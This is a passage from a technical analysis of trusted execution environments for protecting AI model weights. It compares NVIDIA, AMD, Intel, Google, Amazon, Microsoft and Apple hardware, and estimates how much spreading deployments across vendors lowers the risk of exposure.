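The main argument against Vera is that the owner can no longer switch to another vendor's CPU. If researchers break TDX, an owner with B200 servers can move the model to AMD hosts and keep the same GPU software. An owner with an NVL72 rack does not have this option because, according to NVIDIA's datasheet, Vera is the only CPU with a coherent connection to Rubin.

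Theft of signing keys would also be more serious. A thief with NVIDIA's keys for both chips could fake an entire server. With an Intel host, a thief who had only the GPU keys would have to connect a fake GPU to a real confidential virtual machine, which would still expose the weights but take more work. Vera's TEE is also new, whereas researchers have been attacking Intel's and AMD's for a decade, so a lack of published flaws in Vera would not yet be reassuring.

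NVIDIA also sells Rubin without Vera, on an eight-GPU board called the HGX Rubin NVL8. Verdict describes the board as being for servers with x86 CPUs, the type made by Intel and AMD. NVIDIA also has reference designs that use the board with Vera. The board could let buyers keep their choice of CPU, but NVIDIA's list for confidential containers does not yet include Rubin, so they would need to confirm that confidential mode works with the host they choose.

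### How much a second CPU vendor helps

Suppose the CPU's TEE and the GPU's TEE each have a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year, independently of each other. A deployment is exposed if either fails, so its chance of exposure that year is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75 per cent.

Suppose that the owner runs two deployments, one with Intel CPUs and one with AMD CPUs, and that both use the same NVIDIA GPU. There is a 5 per cent chance that a flaw in the GPU's design breaks both deployments. If the GPU has no such flaw, both deployments fail only if both CPUs do, which adds 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.24 per cent. The total chance that both fail is therefore about 5.2 per cent. If the GPUs also had independent designs, that chance would be 0.0975 × 0.0975, or about 0.95 per cent.

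| Two deployments with | Chance that both fail | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| The same CPU and GPU designs | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| Different CPUs, same GPU design | 5.2% | 14.3% |
| Different CPUs and different GPUs | 0.95% | 18.5% |

The shared GPU alone creates a 5 per cent chance of losing both deployments, so even perfect CPUs would lower the total only from 5.2 to 5 per cent. A second CPU vendor therefore provides almost all the benefit that CPUs can, and any large further reduction has to come from a different accelerator.

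The chance that both designs fail matters to an owner who wants a safe place to move the model after one is broken. The last column matters more for keeping the weights secret, and its figures get worse with each added design.

The calculation also assumes that Intel's and AMD's failures are unrelated, and the 2025 physical attacks are a reason to doubt that. Adding a 2 per cent chance of an attack that breaks both CPUs raises the chance of a double failure from 5.2 to about 7.1 per cent with a shared GPU design, and from 0.95 to about 2.9 per cent with different GPUs.

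The same reasoning partly supports Vera. If one company makes both chips, their failures are more likely to have a common cause, such as a shared design error or a leaked key. In the extreme case, the CPU and GPU would always fail together. A single deployment would then have a 5 per cent chance of failure instead of 9.75 per cent, provided Vera's TEE is as sound as Intel's or AMD's. But a second Vera Rubin deployment would add no protection, because it would fail at the same time as the first.

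### Running the model on CPUs alone

An owner can avoid the shared GPU by running the model on CPUs alone. On the same assumptions, a CPU-only deployment has a 5 per cent chance of failure, and two deployments on independent CPUs have a 0.25 per cent chance of both failing. CPUs also offer more choice, since *EnclaveX* (2026) lists CPU TEEs from Intel and AMD as well as Arm's CCA, each with its root of trust in the vendor's own hardware. But CPU-only deployments are slower, because CPUs have far less arithmetic power and memory bandwidth than GPUs.

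*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measures how fast language models run inside Intel's TEEs. The researchers, at ETH Zurich, ran Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used two servers, each with two Intel Emerald Rapids processors. Each processor had 32 cores in the cheaper server and 60 in the other. The researchers chose Intel over AMD partly for its Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), circuits that speed up the matrix multiplications in a language model. Intel supported the study and supplied hardware.

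The researchers compared four ways of running the model: directly on the machine, in an ordinary virtual machine, in a TDX virtual machine, and in SGX, which protects a single process. For SGX they used Gramine, a thin software layer that lets an existing program run inside the TEE with few changes. They stored each parameter as either a 16-bit or an 8-bit number.

On a single processor, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 128, SGX reduced performance by 4.8 to 6.2 per cent compared with running directly on the machine. TDX reduced it by 5.5 to 10.7 per cent. Part of the TDX figure is the ordinary overhead of using a virtual machine, and TDX's own protections accounted for 3 to 7 per cent. Five other models with 6 to 8 billion parameters had overheads of 3.1 to 13.1 per cent.

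The standard for acceptable service in these tests was 200 milliseconds per word, an average human reading speed. Every test on one processor met it comfortably. The 70-billion-parameter model did not, because it was too large for the memory attached to one processor and had to use both.

Using two processors also made the TEEs less efficient. The overhead of TDX rose to between 12 and 24 per cent, and that of SGX to as much as 230 per cent. Part of the overhead came from encrypting data that crossed between the processors. The rest came from Intel's drivers, which did not keep data in the memory nearest to the processor using it, and better drivers could reduce this part.

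By a rough estimate, the main obstacle for the largest model is memory speed rather than the TEE. Each processor in the cheaper server has eight memory modules that can together deliver about 307 gigabytes per second. At 16 bits per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter model occupies about 14 gigabytes, and the processor has to read all of it for each new token, which takes at least 46 milliseconds. The 13-billion-parameter model takes at least 85 milliseconds. The 70-billion-parameter model occupies 140 gigabytes, and even with both processors reading at full speed it takes at least about 228 milliseconds, so it would miss the 200-millisecond standard even without a TEE. Storing this model at 8 bits per parameter would halve the minimum time.

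Serving several users at once makes better use of each pass through the weights. When Chrapek and colleagues processed 64 requests together at 16 bits per parameter, the throughput lost to TDX fell to about 2 per cent. Without AMX, the 8-bit models lost up to 96 per cent of their throughput, largely because Intel's software had no efficient alternative for 8-bit arithmetic.

For small jobs, CPUs can also be cheaper. At 2025 cloud prices, generating text with the 7-billion-parameter model cost up to twice as much on a confidential H100 as in TDX. The CPU's advantage disappeared at about 128 simultaneous requests. It was even more sensitive to prompt length, because prefill requires a lot of arithmetic. In a test with four requests at a time, doubling the prompt length turned the CPU's 86 per cent cost advantage into a 10 per cent disadvantage.

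These results show that CPU-only inference is practical for models of up to about 13 billion parameters with short prompts and few simultaneous users. Document search is also suitable, since a search database and its ranking models ran only 6 to 7 per cent slower entirely inside TDX than without protection.

Newer models and hardware could raise the limit on size. Llama 2 is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. Qwen 3.5, which NVIDIA used for its B300 benchmark, has 397 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion per token. At 8 bits per parameter, it would fit in the memory of the cheaper ETH server, and reading the active parameters would take at least about 28 milliseconds per token for a single user, based on memory speed alone. The two-processor penalties would add to that time in a real deployment.

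NVIDIA's Vera CPU has up to 1.5 terabytes of memory and can read it at up to 1.2 terabytes per second, about four times as fast as one processor in the cheaper ETH server. By the same estimate, it could produce a token from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in about 117 milliseconds with 16-bit weights. But it would not help an owner who chose CPUs to avoid depending on NVIDIA.

The evidence for switching between CPU vendors is also incomplete. Chrapek and colleagues did not test AMD's TEE, but they expected its overheads to be similar to TDX's because the two work in much the same way and had performed similarly in earlier benchmarks. Similar overheads would be weak evidence of similar total speed, since their fastest results depended on AMX and on software that Intel had tuned for its own processors.

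Reading speed is also a low standard for models that reason at length before they answer. At 200 milliseconds per token, a model that generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 33 minutes to begin its reply.

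## AMD's accelerators and others sold on the open market

AMD is the most obvious second vendor because it sells both a CPU with an established TEE and GPUs big enough for the largest models. For years, a confidential virtual machine on an AMD CPU could keep its memory secret from the operator, but data lost that protection when it moved to an AMD GPU. The Instinct MI455X, which AMD launched in July 2026, belongs to the first Instinct family that AMD presents as part of one protected system with the CPU.

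### How a device enters an SEV-SNP virtual machine

SEV-SNP divides a virtual machine's memory into private pages, which the CPU encrypts with a key unique to that virtual machine, and shared pages, which the host can read. The hardware records each page's owner and checks that record when software or a device requests access. By default, SEV-SNP treats every device as part of the untrusted host, so a GPU can use only the shared pages.

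AMD (2023) designed SEV Trusted I/O (SEV-TIO) to lift this restriction. It lets a virtual machine give a chosen device access to its private pages if the device supports TDISP. The AMD Secure Processor, a security subsystem inside the CPU, manages this process for the host, and a security module in the device manages it on the device side.

The process starts when the host detects a device with TDISP and has the Secure Processor contact it. The Secure Processor and the device open an SPDM session, using the identity key in the device's certificate. The host's software relays their messages but cannot read them once the two have agreed on keys. They then use the session to set up Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), the part of the PCIe standard that encrypts the link. Only the CPU's PCIe port and the device hold the IDE keys, so any switch between them cannot read the data it forwards.

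Next, the host assigns the device to the virtual machine and asks the Secure Processor to lock it. A locked device does no work, and if the host tries to change one of its security settings, the device either rejects the change or enters an error state. The virtual machine can therefore inspect the device without the host reconfiguring it partway through.

The virtual machine checks the device's certificate chain, its attestation report and an interface report, which describes where the device's control registers should appear in the virtual machine's memory. Without the interface report, a malicious hypervisor could map those addresses in the wrong order or to a different device, and the virtual machine would send its commands to the wrong place.

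If the virtual machine accepts the device, the Secure Processor marks the register pages as valid and switches the device from locked to running. It also records the device's permissions in a table that the hypervisor cannot change. The IOMMU, the circuit that translates the memory addresses devices use, checks this table before it lets the device reach a private page. An accepted GPU can fetch weights from private memory without a bounce buffer.

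The host can take the device back at any time, even if the virtual machine has stopped responding. SEV-TIO therefore protects the secrecy of the tenant's data but does not guarantee that the device stays available. TDISP requires the device to erase that data before returning to the unlocked state, in which the host can assign it to another tenant.

### Why the MI355X and its predecessors were bridged accelerators

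A CPU cannot supply these protections for a device, which needs its own identity key, a way to measure its firmware, encryption hardware at its end of the link, and internal barriers between the host's driver and the tenant's data. AMD lists the EPYC 9005 as its first CPU generation with Trusted I/O, but a GPU still had to provide the device-side features.

AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* (2026) presents the MI400 family, which includes the MI455X, as extending the trusted domain to the GPU through TDISP. This implies that earlier Instinct GPUs, from the MI300X to the MI355X, were outside it.

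If a model owner attaches an MI300X to an SEV-SNP virtual machine, the virtual machine has to decrypt the weights and copy them to shared memory, where both the GPU and the host can read them. Keeping the weights encrypted until they reached the GPU would not help, because the GPU would need the decryption key, and a host with access to the GPU's memory could copy the key or the decrypted weights. NVIDIA avoided this problem on Hopper with a firewall inside the GPU and its own encryption between the driver and the GPU. AMD acknowledged in 2023 that a GPU has to take part in any such scheme because it works on unencrypted data.

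The older Instinct GPUs have features for separating tenants from each other. AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.2.0 release notes* (2026) list support on the MI300X and MI355X for SR-IOV, a PCIe feature that presents one device as several virtual ones. In some configurations, either GPU can serve up to eight virtual machines. But the host's driver still controls the physical GPU, so every tenant has to trust the host. To run secret weights on this hardware, a model owner needs a host with strict limits on software and staff, because the GPU doesn't isolate the weights from the host.

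### What AMD claims for the MI455X

In a white paper on CDNA 5, the MI455X's architecture, AMD describes a root of trust in the GPU's silicon that blocks untrusted firmware and supports SPDM. The GPU also has a TEE with Trusted I/O. When a virtual machine uses several GPUs, its security domain extends across all of them without having to trust the host's operating system.

Traffic between the GPUs in a rack travels over UALoE, a version of the Ultra Accelerator Link protocol that uses Ethernet hardware. A cryptographic unit in each GPU's interface can encrypt this traffic with AES-256-GCM. Any confidential model too large for one GPU depends on this encryption.

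The encryption is optional, so a model owner needs evidence that the operator has turned it on. AMD does not say whether the GPU's attestation report includes this setting, or whether the switches decrypt data passing between GPUs. AMD's Helios rack has 12 switches in six trays, and each tray has a Ryzen CPU and a boot drive to help manage its switches. If the switches decrypt the data, a model owner has to trust them and their management software too.

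AMD describes this encryption only for links within a rack. Racks communicate over a separate network, so a model spread across two racks would need another form of encryption for the traffic between them.

The white paper does not establish whether the GPU encrypts its 432 gigabytes of HBM4 memory, and NVIDIA has not made this clear for Rubin either.

It is also unclear what tools are available for checking an MI455X. SPDM standardises how a device delivers its measurements, but the manufacturer decides what many of them mean. A key service therefore needs AMD's root certificate for the GPU, a list of approved firmware measurements and a way to learn which devices have been revoked. AMD publishes certificates and an attestation library for its EPYC CPUs, but its white paper on the MI455X mentions neither an equivalent for the GPU nor anything comparable to NVIDIA's attestation service.

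An operator can divide an MI455X into up to eight partitions, each with 54 gigabytes of memory, and give them to different virtual machines. TDISP suits this arrangement because it can lock and admit each virtual device separately. If AMD supports partitioning in confidential mode, several small models with different owners could share one GPU, whereas NVIDIA assigns whole GPUs. AMD states that the partitions are securely isolated from each other, but it does not state that each can belong to a different confidential virtual machine.

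The white paper's performance figures are theoretical peaks and don't measure how much speed the GPU loses when its TEE and link encryption are active.

### A host link that is not PCIe

The biggest technical question is about the link between the CPU and the GPU. AMD defines Trusted I/O for PCIe devices. *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) explains that TDISP also applies to CXL, a related standard for connecting processors and memory. The MI455X's main link to the CPU is AMD's own Infinity Fabric, rather than PCIe or CXL. *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia’s Rubin directly* (Peddie, 2026) describes Infinity Fabric as a replacement for PCIe between the two chips. The GPU's PCIe ports connect it to network cards.

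SEV-TIO, as AMD described it in 2023, encrypts the host link with IDE, which is part of PCIe. AMD might run the PCIe protocols over Infinity Fabric's wiring, or it might have built its own equivalent. The white paper mentions encryption on the links between GPUs but not on the host link. If the host link were unencrypted, someone who opened the server and tapped that link could read the weights as they loaded, even with every other protection switched on.

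Infinity Fabric also gives the CPU coherent access to the GPU's memory, so software on the CPU can read that memory almost as if it were the CPU's own. The hardware must therefore distinguish the confidential virtual machine from the host at each access. SEV-SNP already does this for CPU memory, and AMD could extend the same checks to GPU memory, but the white paper does not explain how AMD does so.

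NVIDIA addressed a similar problem on Vera Rubin by encrypting the link and using TDISP over it. AMD says the MI400 family uses TDISP, which suggests that it has done the same, but a model owner would still need documentation or a test before relying on it.

### From announcement to outside testing

A vendor can document a security feature long before a model owner can use it. The MI455X has fully completed the first of five steps and partly completed some of the others.

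In its launch statement for the product, AMD (2026) listed secure boot and encrypted GPU-to-GPU links among the features of the whole MI400 series. The other model in the series, the MI430X for scientific computing and government AI projects, is due in 2027.

Helios is shipping, but the scale is uncertain. ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026) reported that Helios was entering production at the July launch. In late November, AMD's product page still described volume deployments as expected in the second half of 2026. AMD supplies Helios as a reference design from which other manufacturers build their own racks, so security settings, firmware updates and delivery dates may differ between suppliers.

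Public software support for the MI455X is incomplete. AMD released version 10.2.0 of ROCm, its GPU software, on 18 November 2026. The release notes' tables of supported drivers and virtualisation set-ups include the MI355X but not the MI455X. Chips and Cheese's *Scrying the AMD GFX1250 LLVM Tea Leaves* identifies the MI455X by the code name gfx1250. The ROCm notes mention gfx1250 in the entries on profiling tools and a matrix-multiplication library, but don't list it among the GPUs supported for vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models. AMD promises on its product page, though, that vLLM will be supported from the first day. The company may be supplying early customers with software outside the public release, but a model owner cannot rely on getting it without a contract.

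Linux has made more progress, although most of it concerns the CPU's side of the connection. AMD engineer Alexey Kardashevskiy has been adding SEV-TIO to the kernel in stages. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, sets out a plan with four phases:

| Phase | What it adds to Linux |
|---|---|
| 1 | Encryption of the PCIe link, controlled by the host |
| 2 | Commands to lock and accept a device, and the interface report |
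| 3 | Direct access between the device and private memory |
| 4 | The device's certificates and measurements |

The order matters for security because a virtual machine that can lock and accept a GPU but cannot obtain its certificates and measurements cannot tell a genuine GPU from an imitation. Kardashevskiy submitted the second phase in February 2026. The Linux Plumbers Conference's *Confidential Computing MC* (2026) lists SEV-TIO support among the features that Linux has since merged, but does not say which phases that includes. In *SEV-TIO implementation challenges*, Kardashevskiy (2026) told the October conference that development was continuing and that the current stages covered basic functionality.

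He also described a hardware limitation. When a page of memory changes owner, the IOMMU has to discard its stored address translations, or a device might keep using an old one. On the EPYC 9005 this requires a software workaround. The next generation, the EPYC 9006, has a proper fix and is the one Helios uses.

The fourth step is renting, and there is no confirmed public offer of an MI455X in a confidential instance. AMD's April list of confidential cloud services includes Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, but the listed services are virtual machines protected by the CPU. A cloud company could rent out MI455Xs without enabling their TEE, and those instances would protect a model owner no more than an MI355X would.

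No independent study of the MI455X's TEE appears to have been published. Gu and colleagues found several leaks in the H100 only after they had access to the hardware and NVIDIA's open driver. AMD develops much of ROCm as open source, which could make the driver easier to study, but that doesn't show what the GPU's firmware does. The lack of published flaws is not yet reassuring, as is also the case for NVIDIA's Vera.

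### Helios as a second chain

Each of the 18 compute trays in a Helios rack has one EPYC CPU and four MI455X GPUs, for a total of 72 GPUs. AMD also supplies the network cards. A model owner who uses Helios therefore depends on AMD for both the CPU and GPU halves of the TEE and for both roots of trust, just as an owner of a Vera Rubin rack depends on NVIDIA.

AMD's Helios needs no NVIDIA certificate, firmware or attestation service, so a stolen NVIDIA key would not help an attacker impersonate it. This is an advantage for an owner who already uses NVIDIA. However, the two companies share suppliers, including TSMC, which makes chips for both.

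The benefit of buying a second vendor's GPUs depends on which CPU hosts the NVIDIA GPUs. AMD's EPYC CPUs also host NVIDIA GPUs, and an owner who combined such servers with Helios would have AMD CPUs in both deployments. On the earlier figures, if a flaw in EPYC affects both generations, the chance of losing both deployments is 5.2 per cent, the same as with a shared GPU design. With Intel hosts for the NVIDIA GPUs, it is 0.95 per cent.

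A Vera Rubin rack and a Helios rack have no such overlap. If failures within one company always happened together, each rack would have a 5 per cent chance of failing, and the chance of both failing would be 0.25 per cent. This is the best case for two single-vendor chains, and it assumes that the MI455X's TEE works as well as NVIDIA's.

The physical attacks of 2025 worked on AMD's Zen 5 CPUs, the generation before the one in Helios. AMD lists mitigations for physical and side-channel attacks among the new features of the EPYC 9006, without specifying which attacks they stop. It is therefore not yet clear whether they would have prevented the 2025 attacks.

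### Intel and Huawei

As with the MI355X, the question for Intel's Gaudi and Huawei's Ascend accelerators is whether they have a TEE of their own. Intel's strength is on the CPU side, where its TDX Connect extension does for TDX virtual machines what SEV-TIO does for SEV-SNP ones. Intel's engineers are adding it to Linux through the same framework as SEV-TIO. But TDX Connect can admit only a device that implements its own side of the protection, so an Intel host does not make a Gaudi a confidential accelerator.

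Ascend comes from a supplier in a different country, which could make its failures less likely to coincide with NVIDIA's or AMD's. But an American company that fears theft by the Chinese state would gain little from a chip whose signing keys are in China, and a Chinese company might have the same objection to American chips. A model owner would need documentation of either accelerator's root of trust, memory isolation and attestation before counting it as another option.

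### What common protocols change

AMD argues that protecting AI requires one security protocol shared by processors, accelerators, storage and network devices. This already has a practical benefit in Linux, where an administrator admits a device to an AMD virtual machine with one command to lock it and another to accept it, and the *coco/TSM* patches for Arm's CCA on the kernel mailing list use the same two commands. Developers from AMD, Intel, Arm and the RISC-V community share the underlying code. The developers who added link encryption to the Linux kernel expected it to remain the only method common to all these architectures for the foreseeable future.

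A common protocol makes it easier for a model owner to add a second vendor. Without one, each combination of CPU and accelerator needs its own admission software, so four CPU designs and three accelerators could require 12 versions. If all seven products use the same protocol, each needs only one implementation. A new accelerator company can also work with existing confidential virtual machines without first persuading every CPU maker to support its product.

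Some work remains specific to each vendor, since the owner still has to decide which manufacturers to trust and which firmware measurements to approve. Microsoft's Starks (2025), in *Discussion*, also points to the problem of moving a running virtual machine to another server. The new server's GPU has a different identity, so the virtual machine has to establish trust again without interrupting its work.

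One developer objected on the Linux kernel mailing list (2024) that TDISP is extremely complex and that a digital signature cannot show whether someone has tampered with the hardware since it left the factory. A GPU with a probe soldered inside could still hold a genuine key and pass every check. This limitation affects all vendors equally, so buying from several does not remove it.

Products that share a design can also share its flaws. If the rules of TDISP allowed a host to change an important setting after the virtual machine had checked it, every product that followed the rules would have the flaw. A mistake in the common Linux code could affect virtual machines on AMD, Intel and Arm CPUs, whereas a mistake in one company's implementation would usually affect only that company. A 2 per cent annual chance of a flaw common to both vendors raises the chance of losing both a Vera Rubin rack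 and a Helios rack from 0.25 to about 2.2 per cent.

Older NVIDIA systems are less exposed to this risk because they use less of the common design. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that still send data through bounce buffers rely on NVIDIA's own encryption instead of IDE, so a flaw in IDE or TDISP could break Helios without affecting them. A flaw in SPDM could affect both, since NVIDIA uses it to set up the session keys. When NVIDIA's customers switch to TDISP for its speed, their systems will share more of these risks with AMD's.

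## Accelerators designed by cloud companies

Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own accelerators and mostly rent them out instead of selling them. Apple designs the chips in the servers behind its AI features. None of these chips depends on NVIDIA's designs or signing keys, so a flaw in NVIDIA's GPUs would not affect them. However, a model owner who rents Amazon's Trainium relies on Amazon both to run the machine and to vouch for the chip, while NVIDIA vouches for the NVIDIA GPUs that Amazon rents out.

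### Native support and bridging

A cloud company can protect its accelerator in either of the two ways that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, by building a TEE into the chip or by bridging the chip to a TEE on the CPU. Bridging suits a company whose chip has little security hardware, because most of the security work happens on the host.

One version of bridging reserves the accelerator for the TEE. The CPU might let only the TEE's cores run code that reaches the accelerator. This version can also use one-way memory, where the TEE writes prompts and weights to an area that only the accelerator can read, and the accelerator writes answers to an area that only the TEE can read. A simpler version treats the whole virtual machine as the TEE, so any accelerator attached to it is already inside the boundary. This gives attackers a larger target because the boundary also contains an operating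 system and its services.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that the unencrypted link may allow side-channel attacks, and that the accelerator still needs memory encryption, internal isolation and a way to turn off its debugging features. A company that added all of these to a bridged chip would have built much of a native TEE, but the chip would still lack an encrypted link to the host and the ability to sign its own report.

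The analysis treats the accelerator as a single device and leaves out the links between accelerators. A large model on TPUs or Trainium runs across many chips, so its owner has to find out separately who could read the traffic between chips.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Before Google announced a confidential TPU for customers, it built a protected system for its own AI features. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes how the system uses Gemini models on TPUs to handle personal requests that need a larger model than a phone can run. The system aims to make the data accessible only to the user, and not even to Google's staff. It does not address the needs of model owners who distrust the operator, since Google owns the models, the chips and the data centres.

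A request first passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's network address from Google. The phone presents an anonymous token in place of the user's identity. It then opens an encrypted session with a front-end server inside an AMD SEV-SNP confidential virtual machine and checks the server's attestation before sending any data. The front end forwards the request to other SEV-SNP machines, which pass it to the servers that run Gemini on TPUs.

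The servers check each other's credentials before they open an encrypted channel. The phone checks only the front end and relies on it to reject any impostor server behind it. Google calls this transitive trust. A serious flaw in the front end's software could therefore expose a prompt even if every TPU were secure.

AMD's TEE does not cover the TPUs. For these, Google relies on a "hardened TPU platform", which it considers comparable to a typical TEE. Titan, a Google-designed security chip, holds keys installed at the factory and anchors measurements of the server's software, from the first modifiable code up to the operating system. If the measurements match Google's reference values, an internal Google service gives the server a secret key. Clients accept only servers that can prove they hold such a key.

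Nobody can open a command shell on these servers, even in an emergency. Google extended its security hardware to TPUs with the sixth generation, Trillium, but it does not separate the protections inside the TPU from those the host enforces. On that evidence, the TPU is closer to a bridged accelerator on a locked-down host than to an H100, which signs its own report and blocks the host from its protected memory.

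Outsiders can check some of the software. Google publishes a cryptographic hash of each application binary in a public ledger before the binary handles any traffic. The hash identifies the binary but doesn't show what it does. Outside auditors can learn that by examining the binaries and source code, which Google opens to them.

At launch, outsiders could not check the attestation of the TPU servers, because Google's service compared the measurements with values Google kept internally. Google promised that a later release would let experts inspect the evidence from both client and server and confirm that it included only binaries Google had approved for Private AI Compute.

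The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system in 2025. It found three faults in the attestation code that could interrupt the service or allow attacks on the protocol. It also found that someone might use timing in the relay to link a request to a user, which Google considered a low risk because so many people share the system. NCC Group's overall judgement was favourable, except for the case in which Google, as a whole organisation, decided to expose the data, and it noted that the system depends on proprietary hardware. A review of design and code cannot rule out a hidden way to read a TPU's memory, or show that Google still runs the same software a year later.

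### TPU 8tx

In late 2025, TPUs lacked confidential computing for cloud customers. Google announced a change on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the TPU 8tx as a system for secure and confidential inference that also suits small-scale training. The intended customers are governments and regulated companies that run valuable models on their most sensitive data.

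The 8tx is a new system built around an existing chip. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* lists its silicon as identical to that of the TPU 8t, Google's chip for large-scale training. Google replaced its own Arm-based Axion CPU with a fifth-generation AMD EPYC and adopted Boardfly, the network it had developed for its TPU 8i inference system. La Rocco reports in *Google*, a news article on the German site ComputerBase, that Google designed this generation so that it could change the memory, network and security functions without designing a new chip each time.

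AMD has given the fullest public account of the mechanism, reported in TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. AMD's SEV works with the TPU to extend the protected environment from the CPU to the accelerators. The system checks each TPU's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. AMD says that prompts, weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit, and that hardware isolation protects them while the TPU is working.

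These steps closely resemble SEV-TIO, which AMD first offered on this generation of EPYC. If Google uses SEV-TIO, the TPU must have its own identity key and implement the device's side of TDISP, which would make it a confidential accelerator. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) reports that the 8tx has a secure enclave in its hardware, which supports this reading. AMD promises encryption on the host and in transit but only isolation inside the TPU, which suggests that the TPU may not encrypt its own high-bandwidth memory. The H100 also isolates its high-bandwidth memory without encrypting it.

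Google has not explained why it chose AMD over Axion. TechRadar points out that all of Google's confidential virtual machines run on AMD SEV or Intel TDX, so an Axion version would have required Google to qualify new hardware first. Google's security staff had also reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor.

AMD, rather than Google, vouches for the CPU half of the system, but this may not protect a model owner's weights once they leave the CPU. If Google controls the keys that identify TPUs, it could certify a false TPU and connect it to a genuine AMD confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine would pass AMD's attestation and then send the weights to the false TPU.

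The 8tx's AMD CPU also reduces the diversity that a TPU adds. As with Helios, an owner whose NVIDIA GPUs have AMD hosts would gain much less from the 8tx than one whose GPUs have Intel hosts, because a flaw in EPYC could break both deployments. Pairing the 8tx with Helios would create a similar problem.

It is not yet clear when customers will be able to use the 8tx. *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that, according to AMD, its CPUs now power the system's hosts. But in mid-November, Google Cloud still listed the 8tx as "coming soon", and Tom's Hardware found no specifications, price or shipping date. According to TechRadar, Google's documentation still stated that customers could not attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines.

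Google claims that the added protection has almost no effect on performance. TechRadar reports that Google claimed up to two times lower latency than the TPU 8t, but La Rocco reports the claim as up to twice the performance. Both comparisons also reflect the change of network, so they don't isolate the TEE's effect on performance.

As with AMD's MI455X, a model owner would need the 8tx's root certificate and approved measurements before releasing a key to it, and would also want to run the verifier independently of Google. TechRadar notes that important security details remain unpublished. The 8tx is a credible plan for a second confidential accelerator, but model owners cannot check it until Google publishes those details.

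### Amazon's Nitro System and Trainium

Amazon's protection for Trainium comes from the server around it. The Nitro System moves networking, storage and management from the main CPU to separate cards that Amazon designs. It also includes a small hypervisor and a security chip that guards the server's firmware. Amazon's staff cannot log in to a running host. They manage it through a fixed set of commands, none of which gives access to a customer's data.

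Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon includes this restriction in its service terms. They also warn that such a restriction is hard for people outside a cloud company to verify, although a third party did so for Nitro. The third party, NCC Group, reviewed the system's design in 2023.

Nitro customers must trust Amazon's hypervisor, which provides much of the protection, so a flaw in it could expose the data. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX instead use the CPU to protect a virtual machine from the hypervisor.

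Nitro Enclaves, which Amazon introduced in 2020, can also keep data from the customer's own administrators. The customer sets aside some of a virtual machine's CPU cores and memory to run a program with no storage, outside network access or login. The program can communicate only with the original virtual machine, over a local channel. It can obtain a signed attestation report, and Amazon's key management service can require that report before releasing a key.

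An enclave has only CPU cores and memory, and the customer cannot attach a GPU or Trainium chip. To use an accelerator, the program would have to send readable weights back to the original virtual machine, exposing them to the administrators the enclave is supposed to keep out. An enclave can therefore protect a key or run a small model, but a large model has to run elsewhere.

In 2025 Amazon extended attestation to entire EC2 instances, the virtual machines it rents out, including those with GPUs or Trainium chips. A model owner builds a machine image and records its expected measurements. The image can omit every means of logging in, so even the owner's administrators cannot enter the running machine. As the instance starts, a virtual security chip called NitroTPM measures its software. These measurements go into a signed report, which the key service checks.

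This corresponds to the version of bridging that treats the whole virtual machine as the TEE. The attestation report gives the owner evidence that the approved software is running, but it comes from Nitro instead of the Trainium chip. The owner therefore has to rely on Nitro to attach a genuine chip and keep other software away from it. In 2024 Amazon also announced plans for an encrypted path to Trainium2, which would make the link harder to tap, but Amazon would still be vouching for both ends.

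Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine of 2026, introduced for servers with its Graviton5 CPU, reduces the need to trust the hypervisor. This small component controls access to the memory of virtual machines, so the rest of the hypervisor no longer needs to do so. Its small size leaves fewer places for mistakes and makes formal verification practical.

Formal verification means proving that a program meets an exact specification. Unlike testing, a proof covers every case within its model. Amazon's engineers described the component's behaviour mathematically and used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to check their proofs. They set out to prove that the code behaves as specified and that one virtual machine cannot read or alter another's data through it.

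The result depends on assumptions about everything outside the code, so the guarantee may fail if the CPU behaves differently from the mathematical model. A proof about memory access also does not rule out leaks through timing or physical attacks unless the model includes them. The customer still needs evidence that a particular server is running the verified code, and that evidence comes from Amazon. A proof for a Graviton5 host does not extend to a Trainium chip or to a server with a different CPU.

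### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft says in its technical description of the Maia 100, the first of its Maia accelerators, that the network protocol between chips supports AES-GCM encryption. This could protect a model's intermediate results as they travel between accelerators, the part of the problem that Pattern Labs and Anthropic left out.

Link encryption does not stop the host from reading a chip's memory, nor does it give a customer a signed report about the chip. A model owner should treat Maia as a bridged accelerator unless Microsoft documents its root of trust, its memory isolation and a way to admit it to a confidential virtual machine. This is becoming more important because Microsoft, according to TechRadar, wants its own chips, including the new Maia 300, to become its main AI hardware.

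### Apple's servers and Google's cloud

Apple faced the problem of attesting its own hardware in 2024, when it introduced Private Cloud Compute to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The service began on servers with Apple's own chips, which combine a CPU and GPU in one package with shared memory, so there is no PCIe link between them for someone who opens the server to tap. The servers also use the Secure Enclave, the security processor that protects keys on Apple's phones.

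Apple records the measurements of its server software in a public log that it can add to but not edit. A user's device encrypts each request only for particular servers whose reported software appears in the log. Apple therefore cannot run different software for one user without either publishing that software's measurement or making the server give a false report.

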